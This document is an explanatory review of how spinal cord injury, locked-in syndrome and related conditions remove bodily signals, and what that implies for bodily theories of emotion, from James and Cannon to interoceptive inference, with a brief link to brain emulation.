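# Emotion and Motivation without Normal Bodily Feedback: Spinal Cord Injury, Locked-in Syndrome and Brain Emulation

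## What bodily signals the brain receives, and which ones each condition removes

When a person is frightened, their heart speeds up, their palms sweat, their muscles tense, and nerves carry signals about these changes back to the brain. Researchers have long disagreed about whether those signals are part of what makes fear feel like fear or merely accompany it. One way to find out is to study people whose brains are largely unharmed but exchange far fewer signals with their bodies. The two main cases are spinal cord injury and locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis with consciousness preserved, usually after a stroke in the front of the brainstem. If feelings depend on signals from the body, these people's feelings should change according to which signals they have lost. Their experience also bears on whole brain emulation, a proposed computer model that would reproduce a particular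 brain's activity closely enough to reproduce the mind, but would have no body unless it was given one.

Spinal cord injury and locked-in syndrome remove different signals, and neither cuts the brain off from the body completely. Afferent signals run from the body to the brain, and efferent signals run from the brain to the body. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, gut activity, temperature and blood chemistry. The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, blood vessels, glands and gut. Its sympathetic branch arouses the body, and its parasympathetic branch helps it rest and recover.

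### The channels between body and brain

The spinal cord is the largest pathway from the body to the brain. It carries touch, pressure, limb position, pain and temperature. *Development of interoception* describes how pain and temperature signals travel along thin fibres from the skin into the cord, then to the brainstem, the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and finally the back of the insula, a fold of cortex that maps the state of the body. The cord also carries some signals from the organs, and *The Mind From Within* includes among these the signals from pain receptors in the airways and stretch receptors in the heart.

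Most everyday signals from the organs bypass the spinal cord. The vagus nerve runs from the skull down the neck, outside the spine, to the heart, lungs, stomach, liver and much of the gut. According to Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, 80 percent of its fibres are afferent, meaning they carry signals towards the brain. These fibres end in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a cluster of cells in the lowest part of the brainstem. The glossopharyngeal nerve, another cranial nerve, carries signals about blood pressure and blood gases from the neck arteries.

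Singer and Damasio also propose that the vagus carries signals within the normal physiological range, while the spinal cord carries urgent ones about pain, temperature and tissue damage. They say this needs more research, and it is part of their larger theory that bodily feeling is the foundation of consciousness, which many neuroscientists reject. If the proposal is even roughly right, a severe spinal cord injury at the neck would block the urgent signals from the body but leave many of the routine ones.

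The skin and muscles of the face connect to the brainstem through cranial nerves rather than the spinal cord, so a person with a cord injury at any level can still smile and feel the smile.

The blood also carries signals to the brain, without using nerves. A barrier keeps most blood-borne substances out of the brain, but a few small regions lack it. Two that Singer and Damasio describe are the area postrema, which detects toxins and can trigger vomiting, and the subfornical organ, which senses salt. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* adds that sensor cells in the organs can release signalling molecules straight into the bloodstream. Hormones, salt, sugar and toxins therefore still reach the brain after any spinal cord injury.

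The brain sends commands to the voluntary muscles through tracts that descend in the front of the brainstem. Its autonomic commands leave the central nervous system in three places, whose positions explain most of the losses described below. *Autonomic Dysfunction and Management after Spinal Cord Injury* (Henke, Billington and Gater, 2022) gives these positions. Sympathetic nerves leave the cord only between the first thoracic segment (T1, at the top of the chest) and the second lumbar segment (L2, in the lower back). Those for the heart leave at T1 to T5, those for the gut at T6 to T11, those for the kidneys at T10 to T12, and those for the bladder and reproductive organs at T10 to L2. Parasympathetic nerves leave from the brainstem, mainly in the vagus nerve, and from sacral segments S2 to S4 at the bottom of the cord, which supply the bladder, lower bowel and sexual organs.

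### Spinal cord injury at three levels

The level and completeness of a spinal cord injury determine which of these channels it cuts. *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes* (Moro, Beccherle and colleagues, 2023) defines the lesion level as the lowest segment at which sensation and movement are still fully normal. Somebody with a C6 injury has normal sensation and movement at the sixth neck segment and impairment from the seventh down. On NINDS's *International Standards for Neurological Classification of SCI Worksheet*, which clinicians fill in, an injury is complete if no sensation or movement survives in the lowest sacral segments, S4 and S5. Partial injuries get grades from B to D.

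A complete injury in the middle of the neck removes movement and feeling in the legs, the trunk and much of the arms. It also cuts off the brain's control of the whole sympathetic system. The brain regions that drive sympathetic arousal (Henke and colleagues name the cingulate and insular cortex, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the medulla) send signals down the spinal cord, and the highest point where sympathetic nerves leave the cord is T1, below the injury. Most of the sympathetic neurons below the injury are still alive and connected to the heart, the vessels and the glands, but they no longer receive input from the brain. The vagus nerve doesn't pass through the spinal cord, so it still carries signals in both directions.

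After a high spinal injury, the brain can still slow the heart through the vagus nerve but can no longer speed it up through the sympathetic nerves. The heart can still beat faster when vagal activity falls, and *Diurnal variation of heart rate variability in individuals with spinal cord injury* attributes the rise in heart rate during exercise mainly to this. Henke and colleagues report that the pulse seldom passes 120 beats a minute, even at maximal effort. Resting blood pressure also tends to be low, and sweating stops below the lesion. The brain can still sense chemicals in the blood, but less adrenaline and noradrenaline circulate, so it receives less of the hormonal signal that normally accompanies fright.

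A fright still produces a bodily response in someone with this injury, though a much reduced one. The heart speeds up somewhat, but the palms stay dry. Breathing changes as far as the diaphragm and the remaining muscles allow. Tears, a dry mouth, the voice and facial expression are preserved because cranial nerves control them, and the brain still receives vagal signals from the chest and stomach.

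Complete thoracic injuries vary more. All of them remove movement and sensation in the legs and spare most or all arm function, but two that look alike on a neurological exam can have sharply different autonomic effects. An injury between T1 and T5 damages the spinal segments that supply the heart. After an injury at mid-chest or lower, the brain keeps its sympathetic control of the heart and upper-body blood vessels, according to *Diurnal variation of heart rate variability in individuals with spinal cord injury*. The adrenal glands, which release adrenaline, usually get their nerves from T7 and T8. Someone with a complete injury at T10 can therefore have sweating hands and a surge of adrenaline, and feel their heart pound, with no sensation in their legs. For the study of emotion, this person is much closer to an uninjured person than to someone with a complete injury in the neck, so research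 that pools the two as "complete spinal cord injury" mixes very different conditions.

An injury confined to the sacral segments removes less still. It removes sensation from the skin around the anus and genitals and from parts of the legs, and it cuts the sacral parasympathetic supply to the bladder, bowel and sexual organs. The whole sympathetic outflow and the vagus remain. In one respect, a sacral injury does more harm than a neck injury, because it destroys the sacral reflex arc, whereas a neck injury disconnects the sacral reflexes from the brain but leaves them working. The SCIRE Project's *Sexual Response in Women With SCI* notes that reflex genital arousal depends on this arc. Arousal that starts with a thought or a sight can survive, because it uses sympathetic nerves that leave the cord higher up.

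### How complete is a complete injury?

Clinicians assign the grade on the worksheet by testing touch, pinprick and movement at the bedside. The grade doesn't cover the autonomic nerves, as *German Transcreation of the International Standards to Document Remaining Autonomic Function* points out, and clinicians examine those separately. A grade A injury might still leave some sympathetic pathways working, and a partial injury might leave none.

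Even some touch fibres can survive an injury classed as complete. Wrigley, Siddall and Gustin (2017), in *New evidence for preserved somatosensory pathways in complete spinal cord injury*, looked for such fibres with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The team stimulated the big toes of 23 people with complete injuries and 21 people without. In 48 percent of the injured group, the brain's touch regions responded although the patients felt nothing (Health Imaging, *Half of spinal cord injury patients may still have connection*). It is unknown whether these unfelt signals can affect emotion, but it isn't safe to assume that a complete injury blocks all input from below the lesion.

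The vagus nerve offers a second route around a spinal injury. Women with complete injuries at T10 or above sometimes report sensation from the vagina and cervix, which textbook anatomy would rule out. *Brain activation during vaginocervical self-stimulation and orgasm in women* (2004) scanned four such women, and one with an incomplete injury, during self-stimulation. The nucleus of the solitary tract, which receives input from the vagus, became active in all five, and three had orgasms. Krhut, Tintera and colleagues (2017), in *Brain activity on fMRI associated with urinary bladder filling*, scanned people with complete injuries between C7 and T5 while their bladders were filled. Filling produced significant brain activity in 8 of the 12 whose scans were usable, and activity in the brainstem nuclei linked to the vagus correlated with the bladder sensations that patients reported.

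Both teams think the vagus nerve carries the signals. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the solitary nucleus also receives fibres from the spinal cord. Activity there could therefore come through the vagus or through spinal fibres that survived the injury undetected, and only three of Krhut's eight responders showed activity in that nucleus. The route may not matter much for emotion. Either way, some signals from below a complete injury do reach the brain in some people, and the bedside examination doesn't show which people.

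### Autonomic dysreflexia

After a high spinal cord injury, sympathetic neurons below the lesion still respond to signals that enter the cord locally. Without inhibition from the brain, they can respond very strongly, which causes a condition called autonomic dysreflexia. It mainly affects people injured at T6 or above.

An attack of autonomic dysreflexia usually starts with a full bladder or a blocked bowel, though an ingrown toenail or tight clothing can be enough. The signal enters the cord below the injury and excites the sympathetic neurons there. Blood vessels narrow in the legs and especially in the gut, whose vascular bed is large, and blood pressure jumps. The adrenal glands may add adrenaline. Henke and colleagues explain that the tissues overreact because they have been short of adrenaline and related chemicals since the injury and have grown more receptors for them. Pressure sensors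 in the neck arteries and the aorta detect the rise, and the brainstem slows the heart through the vagus nerve and widens the vessels above the lesion. Its signals to relax the vessels below the lesion can't get through. The pressure stays up until someone finds the trigger, and systolic pressure can pass 300 millimetres of mercury, enough to cause a stroke. When the injury is below T6, the brain usually still controls the gut's vessels, and *Cardiovascular Dysfunction Presenting as Autonomic Dysreflexia* gives this as the reason lower injuries rarely lead to attacks.

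The person feels a pounding headache, flushing and sweating above the injury, a blocked nose and blurred vision. In the first recorded case, from 1890, an 18-year-old with a C7 injury had tingling over the chest, a soaking sweat and a bright red rash for fifteen or twenty minutes every time a catheter went in. Lists of symptoms, such as the one in *Intraspinal Plasticity Associated With the Development of Autonomic Dysreflexia*, also include anxiety, even though the trigger is the bladder and not a threat. The lists don't separate anxiety caused by the bodily reaction itself from a reasonable fear of having a stroke.

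Estimates of how common autonomic dysreflexia is vary widely. *Intraspinal Plasticity Associated With the Development of Autonomic Dysreflexia* gives 20 to 70 percent of people with long-standing injuries. *Acute Pulmonary Oedema and Hypercapnic Respiratory Failure* gives 48 to 91 percent of those injured at or above T6, and attributes the range to differences in injuries and diagnostic criteria. Henke and colleagues report that 92 percent of those injured above T6 experience it within the first year. Even the low figures mean that many people with high injuries, whose bodies supposedly no longer contribute to emotion, get occasional bursts of very strong bodily arousal unrelated to what is on their minds.

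### Locked-in syndrome

In 1966 the neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner defined locked-in syndrome as a loss of efferents (nerve signals leaving the brain) that paralyses all four limbs and the lower cranial nerves without loss of consciousness. The usual cause is a blocked artery that kills tissue in the front of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. The tracts that carry voluntary commands to the limbs, face and throat all run through this small area.

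Clinicians distinguish three types of locked-in syndrome, following earlier work by Bauer (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024, *Locked‐in syndrome*). In the classic type, the patient can only blink and move the eyes up and down. In the incomplete type, some other voluntary movement remains, often in a finger or toe. In the total type, the patient cannot move even the eyes, and doctors need an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to establish that the person is conscious. Whether a case is diagnosed as classic or incomplete can depend on who observes the patient. Hordila and colleagues describe a Spanish man, paralysed by a stroke in 1999, whose doctors at first said that he would only ever move his eyes. His wife saw small movements that she was sure were deliberate, but the doctor put them down to spasms. She persisted, and the diagnosis changed from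 classic to incomplete. He now writes with a joystick under one finger.

Sensation mostly survives in locked-in syndrome, because the pathways that carry it lie further back in the pons than the motor tracts and a stroke in the front can miss them. Moro and colleagues, in their 2023 review, describe the syndrome as whole-body paralysis without sensory deficits, but *Locked-In Syndrome*, a systematic review of long-term care, lists sensory loss among the core features. Larger strokes remove some sensation, so it is not spared in every patient. The damage may also extend beyond the pons. *Diffusion tensor imaging reveals diffuse white matter injuries in locked-in syndrome patients* used a type of MRI that maps nerve-fibre tracts and found injury well beyond the site of the stroke.

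The standard definitions of locked-in syndrome don't cover the heart, sweat glands or gut. Going by the anatomy, the brain should keep most of its autonomic control, since the vagus and the medulla's sympathetic centres lie below the damage and the commands from the hypothalamus run mainly behind it. If so, a person with classic locked-in syndrome who hears terrible news can still feel their heart race and their stomach lurch, though they can't cry out, frown, tense up or leave the room. A person with a high spinal cord injury can cry out and frown, but most of the bodily arousal doesn't occur. Locked-in syndrome therefore mainly tests whether emotion needs expression and action, while a high cord injury mainly tests whether it needs arousal and the sensation of it. The two tests overlap somewhat, because the paralysis in locked-in syndrome also removes the feedback from frowning and most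 of the feedback from moving the limbs.

Motor neuron disease can cause the same paralysis. In its most common form, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the nerve cells that drive the muscles die over months or years, and some patients end up locked in. These cases are much harder to interpret as evidence about bodily feedback. Moro and colleagues excluded the disease from their 2023 review because it damages the brain directly from an early stage. *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us* (Moro, Scandola and Aglioti, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, notes that problems with planning and language are frequent, and that it is hard to tell whether the disease or the paralysis causes them. *Dysautonomia in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports impaired autonomic control of the heart from the early stages, and worse impairment in patients whose speech and swallowing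 muscles are affected. If a locked-in patient with this disease feels less, or feels differently, the missing signals are only one possible cause.

### The conditions side by side

Two further conditions help separate the channels. In pure autonomic failure, the autonomic nerves outside the brain and spinal cord degenerate, while movement and sensation stay normal. In rare cases, people lose the large sensory fibres, and with them touch and the sense of limb position below the neck, but they still feel pain and temperature and keep their muscle strength. The table shows the typical pattern for each condition, but individual patients vary. The autonomic entries for the classic locked-in state are predictions from anatomy.

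| Channel | Complete neck injury | Complete mid-chest injury | Sacral injury | Classic locked-in (stroke) | Locked-in (motor neuron disease) | Pure autonomic failure | Large-fibre loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch and limb position, from the body | Lost below lesion | Lost below chest | Lost around pelvis and in parts of legs | Mostly survives | Mostly survives | Survives | Lost |
| Pain and temperature, from the body | Lost below lesion | Lost below chest | Lost around pelvis and in parts of legs | Mostly survives | Mostly survives | Survives | Survives |
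| Organ signals through the vagus | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive | Uncertain | Mostly survive | Mostly survive |
| Sensation from the face | Survives | Survives | Survives | Mostly survives | Mostly survives | Survives | Varies |
| Blood chemistry sensed in the brain | Survives, with less adrenaline | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, with less noradrenaline | Survives |
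| Commands to limbs and trunk | Lost below lesion | Legs and lower trunk lost | Pelvic floor and parts of legs lost | Lost | Lost | Survive | Survive, poorly guided |
| Commands to the face | Survive | Survive | Survive | Lost except blinking | Lost or nearly so | Survive | Survive |
| Sympathetic outflow under brain control | Lost | Heart and arms keep it; lower body loses it | Survives | Probably survives | Often disturbed | Fails | Mostly survives |
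| Vagal outflow | Survives | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Often disturbed | Partly fails | Mostly survives |
| Sacral parasympathetic outflow under brain control | Lost | Lost | Lost | Probably survives | Uncertain | Fails | Mostly survives |

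## Ways in which emotion might depend on the body

Predicting how the loss of bodily signals will affect a patient's feelings requires some theory of what those signals do. Writers on emotion have defended at least five different claims about the signals' role, and they often switch between these claims within an argument. A finding can refute one claim without refuting the others.

### Five claims and what they predict

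The identity claim, the boldest, holds that an emotion is only the perception of bodily change. On the necessity claim, an emotion may be more than that, but nobody can feel any emotion without some feedback from the body. On the intensity claim, feedback determines only how strongly a person feels, while something else, such as their judgement of the situation, determines what they feel. On the differentiation claim, fear and anger feel different because the body responds differently in each. The developmental claim holds that the brain needs feedback while it is building its capacity for emotion, but can manage without it afterwards.

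| Claim | Prediction after a complete cervical (neck) injury | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each emotion shrinks to the bodily changes the person can still feel. Fear loses a great deal, tearful grief less. | Fear that feels just as it did before, although its bodily part has mostly gone |
| Necessity | Feelings continue, because the face, the vagus nerve and the blood still supply signals. | None in this group; only a person with no bodily signals at all could refute it |
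| Intensity | The same emotions, but weaker, above all fear and anger. The higher the lesion, the weaker they are. | Equal strength at every lesion level, in groups large enough to show a difference |
| Differentiation | Emotions blur into one another, unless the face and vagus carry enough to tell them apart. | Sharply distinct emotions in people who have lost facial feedback too |
| Developmental | Adults keep normal emotions after injury. People injured in infancy may not. | Lasting loss in adults that only the missing feedback can explain, or normal emotion without any early feedback |

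Evidence from spinal cord injury can hardly refute the necessity claim, that emotion requires some bodily feedback, because some signals from the body always reach the brain. If the developmental claim is right, and emotion needs bodily feedback mainly while it is developing, then age at injury should matter more than lesion level. This claim is also the most favourable to an emulation copied from an adult brain, since that brain would already have had years of feedback.

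### James and Lange

William James argued in *What is an Emotion?* (1884) that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes. On his account, the sight of a bear directly sets off changes in the muscles, heart, breathing and gut, and fear is the feeling of those changes as they happen. This reverses the common-sense order, in which a person feels frightened and then runs. Without the bodily changes, James thought, a person might still see the bear and judge it best to run, but wouldn't feel afraid. He limited the theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, anger and rapture, and set aside quieter pleasures, such as those of a solved problem or a pleasing arrangement of colours.

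James's main argument was a thought experiment in which he imagined a strong fear without the feelings of a quick heartbeat, shallow breathing, trembling lips, weak limbs and gooseflesh. He found that only a cold intellectual perception remained. Some of the people he asked disagreed. He thought many of them had misunderstood the question, but that is a weak reply because both sides were relying on introspection.

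James also described the kind of patient who could test his theory, someone with no sensation inside or outside the body but with movement and intelligence intact. Emotional apathy in such a person would strongly support the theory, while strong emotional feeling would "completely overthrow" it. Neither spinal cord injury nor locked-in syndrome fits this description, because both cause paralysis and leave some sensation intact.

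The nearest case James knew of was a patient of the German physician Strümpell, a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who could feel nothing anywhere in his body and had the use of only one eye and one ear. The boy showed shame when he soiled his bed, and grief when he saw a favourite dish that he could no longer taste. He quarrelled with the hospital attendants and feared punishment. James reasonably answered that outward signs don't prove an inner feeling, and that nobody had asked the boy what he felt. But he added that losing the body's contribution would at least diminish the "volume" of the feeling, which is the intensity claim. The identity claim implies that a boy with no bodily sensation would have no such feelings at all.

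Ten years later, James answered his critics in *The Physical Basis of Emotion* (1894). One had pointed out that a caged bear frightens nobody. James agreed that people react to a "total situation", including the idea that the bear might kill them, but he still held that the feeling arises from the body's reaction. He also now called the invisible changes in the internal organs "by far the most essential". On this revised view, losing sympathetic drive to the heart and blood vessels after a neck injury should affect emotion much more than losing feeling in the skin and limbs.

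The 1894 paper also described a new patient, a man of 44 examined by the French physician Sollier. He had no feeling on any surface of his body, no hunger, and only a rare, faint sense of his heartbeat. The man said that he neither loved nor disliked anybody. His wife's visits gave him "a stroke in the stomach", and then he wanted her to leave. Sollier also hypnotised two women and suggested that they had lost sensation. Their emotions stayed almost normal when he suggested a loss at the body's surface, but a suggested loss in the internal organs alone removed their emotions almost as fully as a suggested loss in both.

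James admitted that hypnotic suggestion is fallible and that damage to the man's nervous system might have caused the apathy directly. The man was also half paralysed, so he did not meet the condition James had set in 1884. Berkley, a Baltimore doctor, reported a contrary case. His patient had lost pain, temperature, pressure, smell, taste and sight, and her touch was badly impaired, yet she laughed at jokes and showed grief, shame and fear. Berkley thought her emotions were only a little less vivid than normal. James pointed to the visceral and muscular sensation she still had. A defender of James can give that answer about any patient with partial loss, including everyone with a spinal cord injury.

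The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory in 1885, independently of James, but he confined it to the circulation. Cannon (1927), in *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, quotes him as attributing all of emotional life to the vasomotor system, the nerves that narrow and widen blood vessels. Lange's evidence included the effects of wine, opium, hashish and cold showers, all of which change the body and the mood together. James thought that Lange had put far too much weight on the vessels. He objected that most people go pale at the height of anger, whereas Lange had treated a flushed face as its essential feature. Of all the versions of the theory, Lange's predicts the greatest loss of emotion after a complete neck injury. Such an injury blocks the brain's commands to nearly all the body's blood vessels, so the patient should feel almost no emotion.

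### Cannon's objections

Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, raised five objections to the idea that emotional feeling comes from the internal organs.

Cannon began with animal experiments. Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs, which disconnected the heart, lungs, stomach and other organs from the brain. The dogs still showed anger, joy, disgust and fear. Cannon and his colleagues had removed the whole sympathetic system from cats, which still hissed, growled and raised a paw at a barking dog. The only missing sign was raised fur. James's theory allows for these results. If the sight of the dog sets off the behaviour directly and the feeling comes afterwards from bodily feedback, a cat without that feedback should act angry but feel little. Cannon conceded that nobody could tell what the animals felt. Human patients make a better test because they can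 report what they feel.

Cannon's second objection was that the same visceral changes occur in very different states. A fast heart, narrowed vessels, raised blood sugar and released adrenaline accompany fear and rage, but also fever, cold and low blood sugar. If those changes made the emotion, fear, rage and a chill should all feel alike. Defenders of James replied that posture and muscle tension differ between emotions even when the visceral changes don't. James himself had suggested in 1894 that extreme emotions do feel alike once a person sets aside the thoughts that go with them. The objection counts against the identity and differentiation claims but not the intensity claim, which needs only one general kind of arousal.

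Next, Cannon argued that the organs are too insensitive to explain emotional feelings. He cited nerves to the viscera with perhaps one sensory fibre for every ten that carry commands, and operations in which surgeons cut or burned the gut of conscious patients without causing discomfort. This objection now looks weak. His ratio doesn't hold for the vagus nerve, most of whose fibres run towards the brain, and signals can affect a mood without producing a sensation that people can locate. Cannon also said that people feel the heart thump because it presses against the chest wall. This matters for spinal patients because a complete spinal cord injury in the neck removes feeling from the chest wall.

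The fourth objection was that the internal organs respond too slowly to be the source of emotion. Smooth muscle takes between a quarter of a second and almost a second to begin responding, the salivary glands take two to four seconds, and the stomach glands take about six minutes. Yet people shown pictures of men and women often had an emotional reaction within 0.8 seconds. The heart and facial muscles respond faster than the glands, and a quick reaction to a picture may be only a liking, with any fuller emotion building later. But the objection still counts against a theory that relies on the internal organs alone.

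Last, Cannon argued that producing the bodily changes artificially doesn't produce the emotion. The Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón had injected many people with adrenaline. They reported palpitations, trembling and a tight throat, and some said they felt "as if afraid" or as if they were about to weep for no reason, while remaining calm. James could have replied that an injection reproduces only some of the bodily changes that a real fright causes. A few of Marañón's subjects did feel real sorrow, with tears, some of them only after he had talked with them about their sick children or dead parents.

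In place of James's theory, Cannon proposed that activity in and near the thalamus travels down to the body and up to the cortex at almost the same moment. The upward signal supplies the feeling, so a spinal cord injury at any level should leave emotion intact. He thought patients with damage on one side of the thalamus were an "insurmountable obstacle" for James. They felt pinpricks, warmth and music more intensely on one side of the body, yet the heart and gut can't react on one side only. But much of that evidence concerns the pleasantness or painfulness of sensations, which James had distinguished from emotion proper.

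Reisenzein and Stephan (2014), in *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, argue that Cannon's second objection to James, that bodily changes are too similar across emotions to explain why they feel different, also applies to Cannon's own theory. In that theory, the same thalamic centres send signals down to the body and up to the cortex. If the downward signals are too coarse to make fear and rage different in the body, the upward signals should be too coarse to make them feel different. They conclude that Cannon's theory is James's theory moved inside the brain.

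### Arousal plus appraisal

In 1962 the American psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer explained results like Marañón's by proposing that an emotion needs both bodily arousal, which sets its strength, and an appraisal, a judgement about what caused the arousal, which determines the kind of emotion. They injected male students with adrenaline and said that it was a vitamin. They told some students correctly that their hearts would pound and their hands would shake, and told others nothing or described the wrong effects. Each student then waited with an actor who clowned about or grew angry. Schachter and Singer expected students with no explanation for their arousal to be more likely to catch the actor's mood.

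The results only partly fitted the prediction. With the clowning actor, the uninformed and misinformed students reported feeling happier than the correctly informed ones. But the students who had received a placebo fell in between, and didn't differ reliably from those with unexplained arousal. So the study showed that a non-emotional explanation for arousal can reduce a feeling, but gave much weaker evidence that adding arousal increases one. Reisenzein and Stephan add that the most common emotion in adrenaline studies was anxiety, mostly in anxious people or in worrying situations. They think the symptoms probably alarmed people, which would make the symptoms a cause of the fear rather than the fear itself.

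The theory predicts that a person with a complete spinal cord injury at the neck will feel the appropriate kinds of emotion, but weakly. George Hohmann's interviews with paralysed veterans in the 1960s seemed to confirm this, though Bob Bermond's group later found otherwise.

### Damasio's two loops

In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio revived much of James's theory and described two ways a feeling can arise. In the body loop, the brain recognises something that matters, such as a car swerving towards the pavement, and sends commands through nerves and hormones that change the body. Signals from the body then update the brain regions that map its state, and the feeling depends on that map and the thoughts that accompany it. In the as-if loop, the regions that would have triggered the bodily change act on the maps directly. The maps take on much the same pattern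 as if the body had responded, so the person feels something although the body has done little or nothing.

In a footnote to his 1884 paper, James considered a related idea, that people might sense outgoing commands to the body before it obeyed them. He thought the evidence was against it.

The as-if loop meets several of Cannon's objections because it doesn't depend on slow organs and can operate without any feedback. It also makes Damasio's theory very hard to refute with patients, because the theory can explain either weaker or undiminished fear after a neck injury. If a man reports weaker fear, the explanation is that he has lost part of his body loop. If he reports fear as strong as ever, the explanation is that his as-if loop has compensated, or that his vagus nerve and face still provide enough feedback.

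Two of Damasio's other claims make the as-if loop testable in principle. He thought that as-if feelings are probably fainter than feelings with a real bodily change behind them, so a large group of patients should show some loss. He also thought that the brain develops the loop as a person grows up, by repeatedly pairing situations with the bodily states they cause. This is a form of the developmental claim, and it predicts trouble for people who never had those pairings. A stricter test would not involve spinal cord injury. If feelings depend on the brain's maps of the body, damage to those maps should impair feeling even in someone whose body and spinal cord are healthy.

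### Interoceptive inference

According to a newer family of theories, the brain unconsciously estimates the state of the body and keeps updating that estimate. The neuroscientist Anil Seth described one version, called interoceptive inference, in 2013. Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kyle Simmons published a related account, with a proposed anatomy, in 2015.

On these theories, the brain first uses the situation and past experience to predict the signals that the body is about to send. Barrett and Simmons attribute these predictions mainly to regions at the front of the insula and in the cingulate cortex. Signals then arrive from the body, chiefly in the middle and back of the insula, and the brain compares them with the prediction. The mismatch is called a prediction error. The brain reduces it either by revising the prediction or by changing the body until the signals match, so predicting a racing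 heart can help to cause one. How far an error shifts the prediction depends on how reliable the brain takes the signal to be. According to the theories, an emotion arises from the resulting estimate of the body's state, along with the brain's account of what caused that state.

A small calculation shows what happens when the signals fail. Put bodily arousal on a scale from 0 to 10, with rest at 2. Someone hears a window break at night, and their brain predicts an arousal of 8. Give the prediction a weight of 1 and a trusted bodily signal a weight of 3. The estimate is the weighted average:

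estimate = (1 × prediction + weight of signal × signal) ÷ (1 + weight of signal)

The numbers are invented, but this is the usual way of combining two uncertain sources.

| Situation | Prediction | Signal | Weight of signal | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninjured person, body responds moderately | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Signal missing, and the brain ignores the channel | 8 | none | 0 | 8 |
| Signal wrong: the channel reports rest | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
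| Signal wrong: a burst of arousal with no threat | 2 | 8 | 3 | 6.5 |

In an uninjured person, the signal from the body lowers an exaggerated prediction. If the signal is missing and the brain gives its absence no weight, the prediction goes uncorrected and the person feels as much fear as the brain expected. If the brain instead treats the absence as evidence that the body is calm, the estimate falls most of the way to its resting level. The same injury and the same noise can therefore produce strong or faint fear, depending on how the brain treats the missing signal.

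Repetition would widen the difference. If the brain used 3.5 as its prediction for the next fright, the same calculation would give about 2.4, and fear would fade with time since the injury. If the brain ignored the channel, there would be no error and the prediction would stay at 8. Real learning would be slower and would draw on other evidence, but the two cases would still diverge.

A real neck injury combines the two. The brain stops receiving signals through the spinal cord, while the vagus nerve still carries accurate signals that the heart has sped up only a little. The injured person also loses one of the two ways of reducing the error, because the brain can no longer raise the body's arousal through the sympathetic nerves. The last row of the table resembles an attack of autonomic dysreflexia in someone who was feeling calm. That person might become anxious, but someone who recognises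 the attack might feel the same flush and pounding headache and check the catheter without becoming anxious.

This account explains more than James's did, but it shares a weakness with the as-if loop. Unless researchers can measure the weights independently, it can fit both weakened and preserved emotion. *Sensing and feeling* (Poerio, Kondo and Moore, 2024) describes one attempt at a more definite prediction. Eccles and colleagues proposed that poorly predicted signals about body position increase interoceptive prediction errors, which then generate emotional experiences. Their data on neurodivergence, unusually flexible joints and emotional dysregulation support the model, but those conditions involve unreliable signals, whereas a complete cord injury removes signals altogether.

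### The dispute over James in 2014

In 2014, *Emotion Review* published a set of papers on James that reached opposite conclusions. Reisenzein and Stephan argued that his central claim is very probably false, for one theoretical reason and one empirical one.

The theoretical objection to James's theory is that many bodily changes aren't emotions. Hiccups, shivering from cold and the effects of caffeine all involve bodily feelings without fear or joy. James answered that these changes are incomplete, and that the emotion would occur if the full set of visceral changes did. Reisenzein and Stephan reply that nobody has identified what makes some bodily feelings emotions and others mere sensations, when both seem to consist of the same elements. The theory therefore doesn't explain why emotions feel the way they do, although it was meant to.

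The empirical reason to doubt that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes is that feelings and bodily changes would have to rise and fall together, and measured links between them are usually much looser than that. Reisenzein and Stephan imagine a child whose fear surges and drops as a wasp hovers nearer and farther away. If fear is the perception of bodily change, the child's heart, blood vessels and sweat glands must change with every surge, slightly before the feeling does. Amusement and smiling are closely linked, with a correlation of about 0.7 within individuals, but most people who feel surprise or disgust don't show the standard expression. Feelings appear to be even less closely linked to heart rate and other internal measures.

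Reisenzein and Stephan also report that curare, Botox injections and facial paralysis reduce feedback from the face but leave emotional experience essentially intact. Beta-blockers, which damp the heart's response to adrenaline, usually don't affect the emotions of healthy people. They do relieve anxiety in some patients, but Reisenzein and Stephan think this happens mainly when a pounding heart was what frightened the patient in the first place. They report that injured and uninjured groups didn't differ significantly in most of the better-designed laboratory studies of spinal cord injury. This result counts more against the identity claim than against the intensity claim, because the identity claim implies a loss large enough for even a small study to detect, while a small study could easily miss a modest drop in intensity.

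In the same issue, Laird and Lacasse's *Bodily Influences on Emotional Feelings* (2014) argues that the evidence supports James. It reviews research on facial expressions, expressive behaviour and visceral responses, and concludes that all of these, along with cues from the situation, are important parts of emotional feeling. The facial experiments are the strongest evidence. People who hold a pen in their teeth, unknowingly making something like a smile, tend to report feeling a little happier.

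Reisenzein and Stephan accept that facial feedback can affect emotion, but they cite a 1987 meta-analysis in which it accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation in feeling. Most of the experiments concern happiness, and the unobtrusive ones on surprise found no effect. A posed face might also affect feeling without the feedback being part of the emotion, for instance by helping people judge what they already feel or by bringing the word "happy" to mind. These are good arguments against the claims that emotion is bodily feedback or requires it, but they are compatible with feedback having some effect on an emotion's intensity. Reisenzein and Stephan describe the usual view among researchers as being that feedback can influence emotion but isn't necessary for it.

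Some philosophers and psychologists think the body is part of emotion but not all of it. Barlassina and Newen argue in *The Role of Bodily Perception in Emotion* (2014) that an emotion is a bodily perception integrated with a representation of something outside the body, such as a bear. This answers the objection that a pounding heart isn't *about* anything. MacCormack and Lindquist (2016) argue that representations of bodily changes may be part of emotion as well as a result of it. Their focus on representations matters for patients, because a brain might still represent a bodily change that the body no longer makes.

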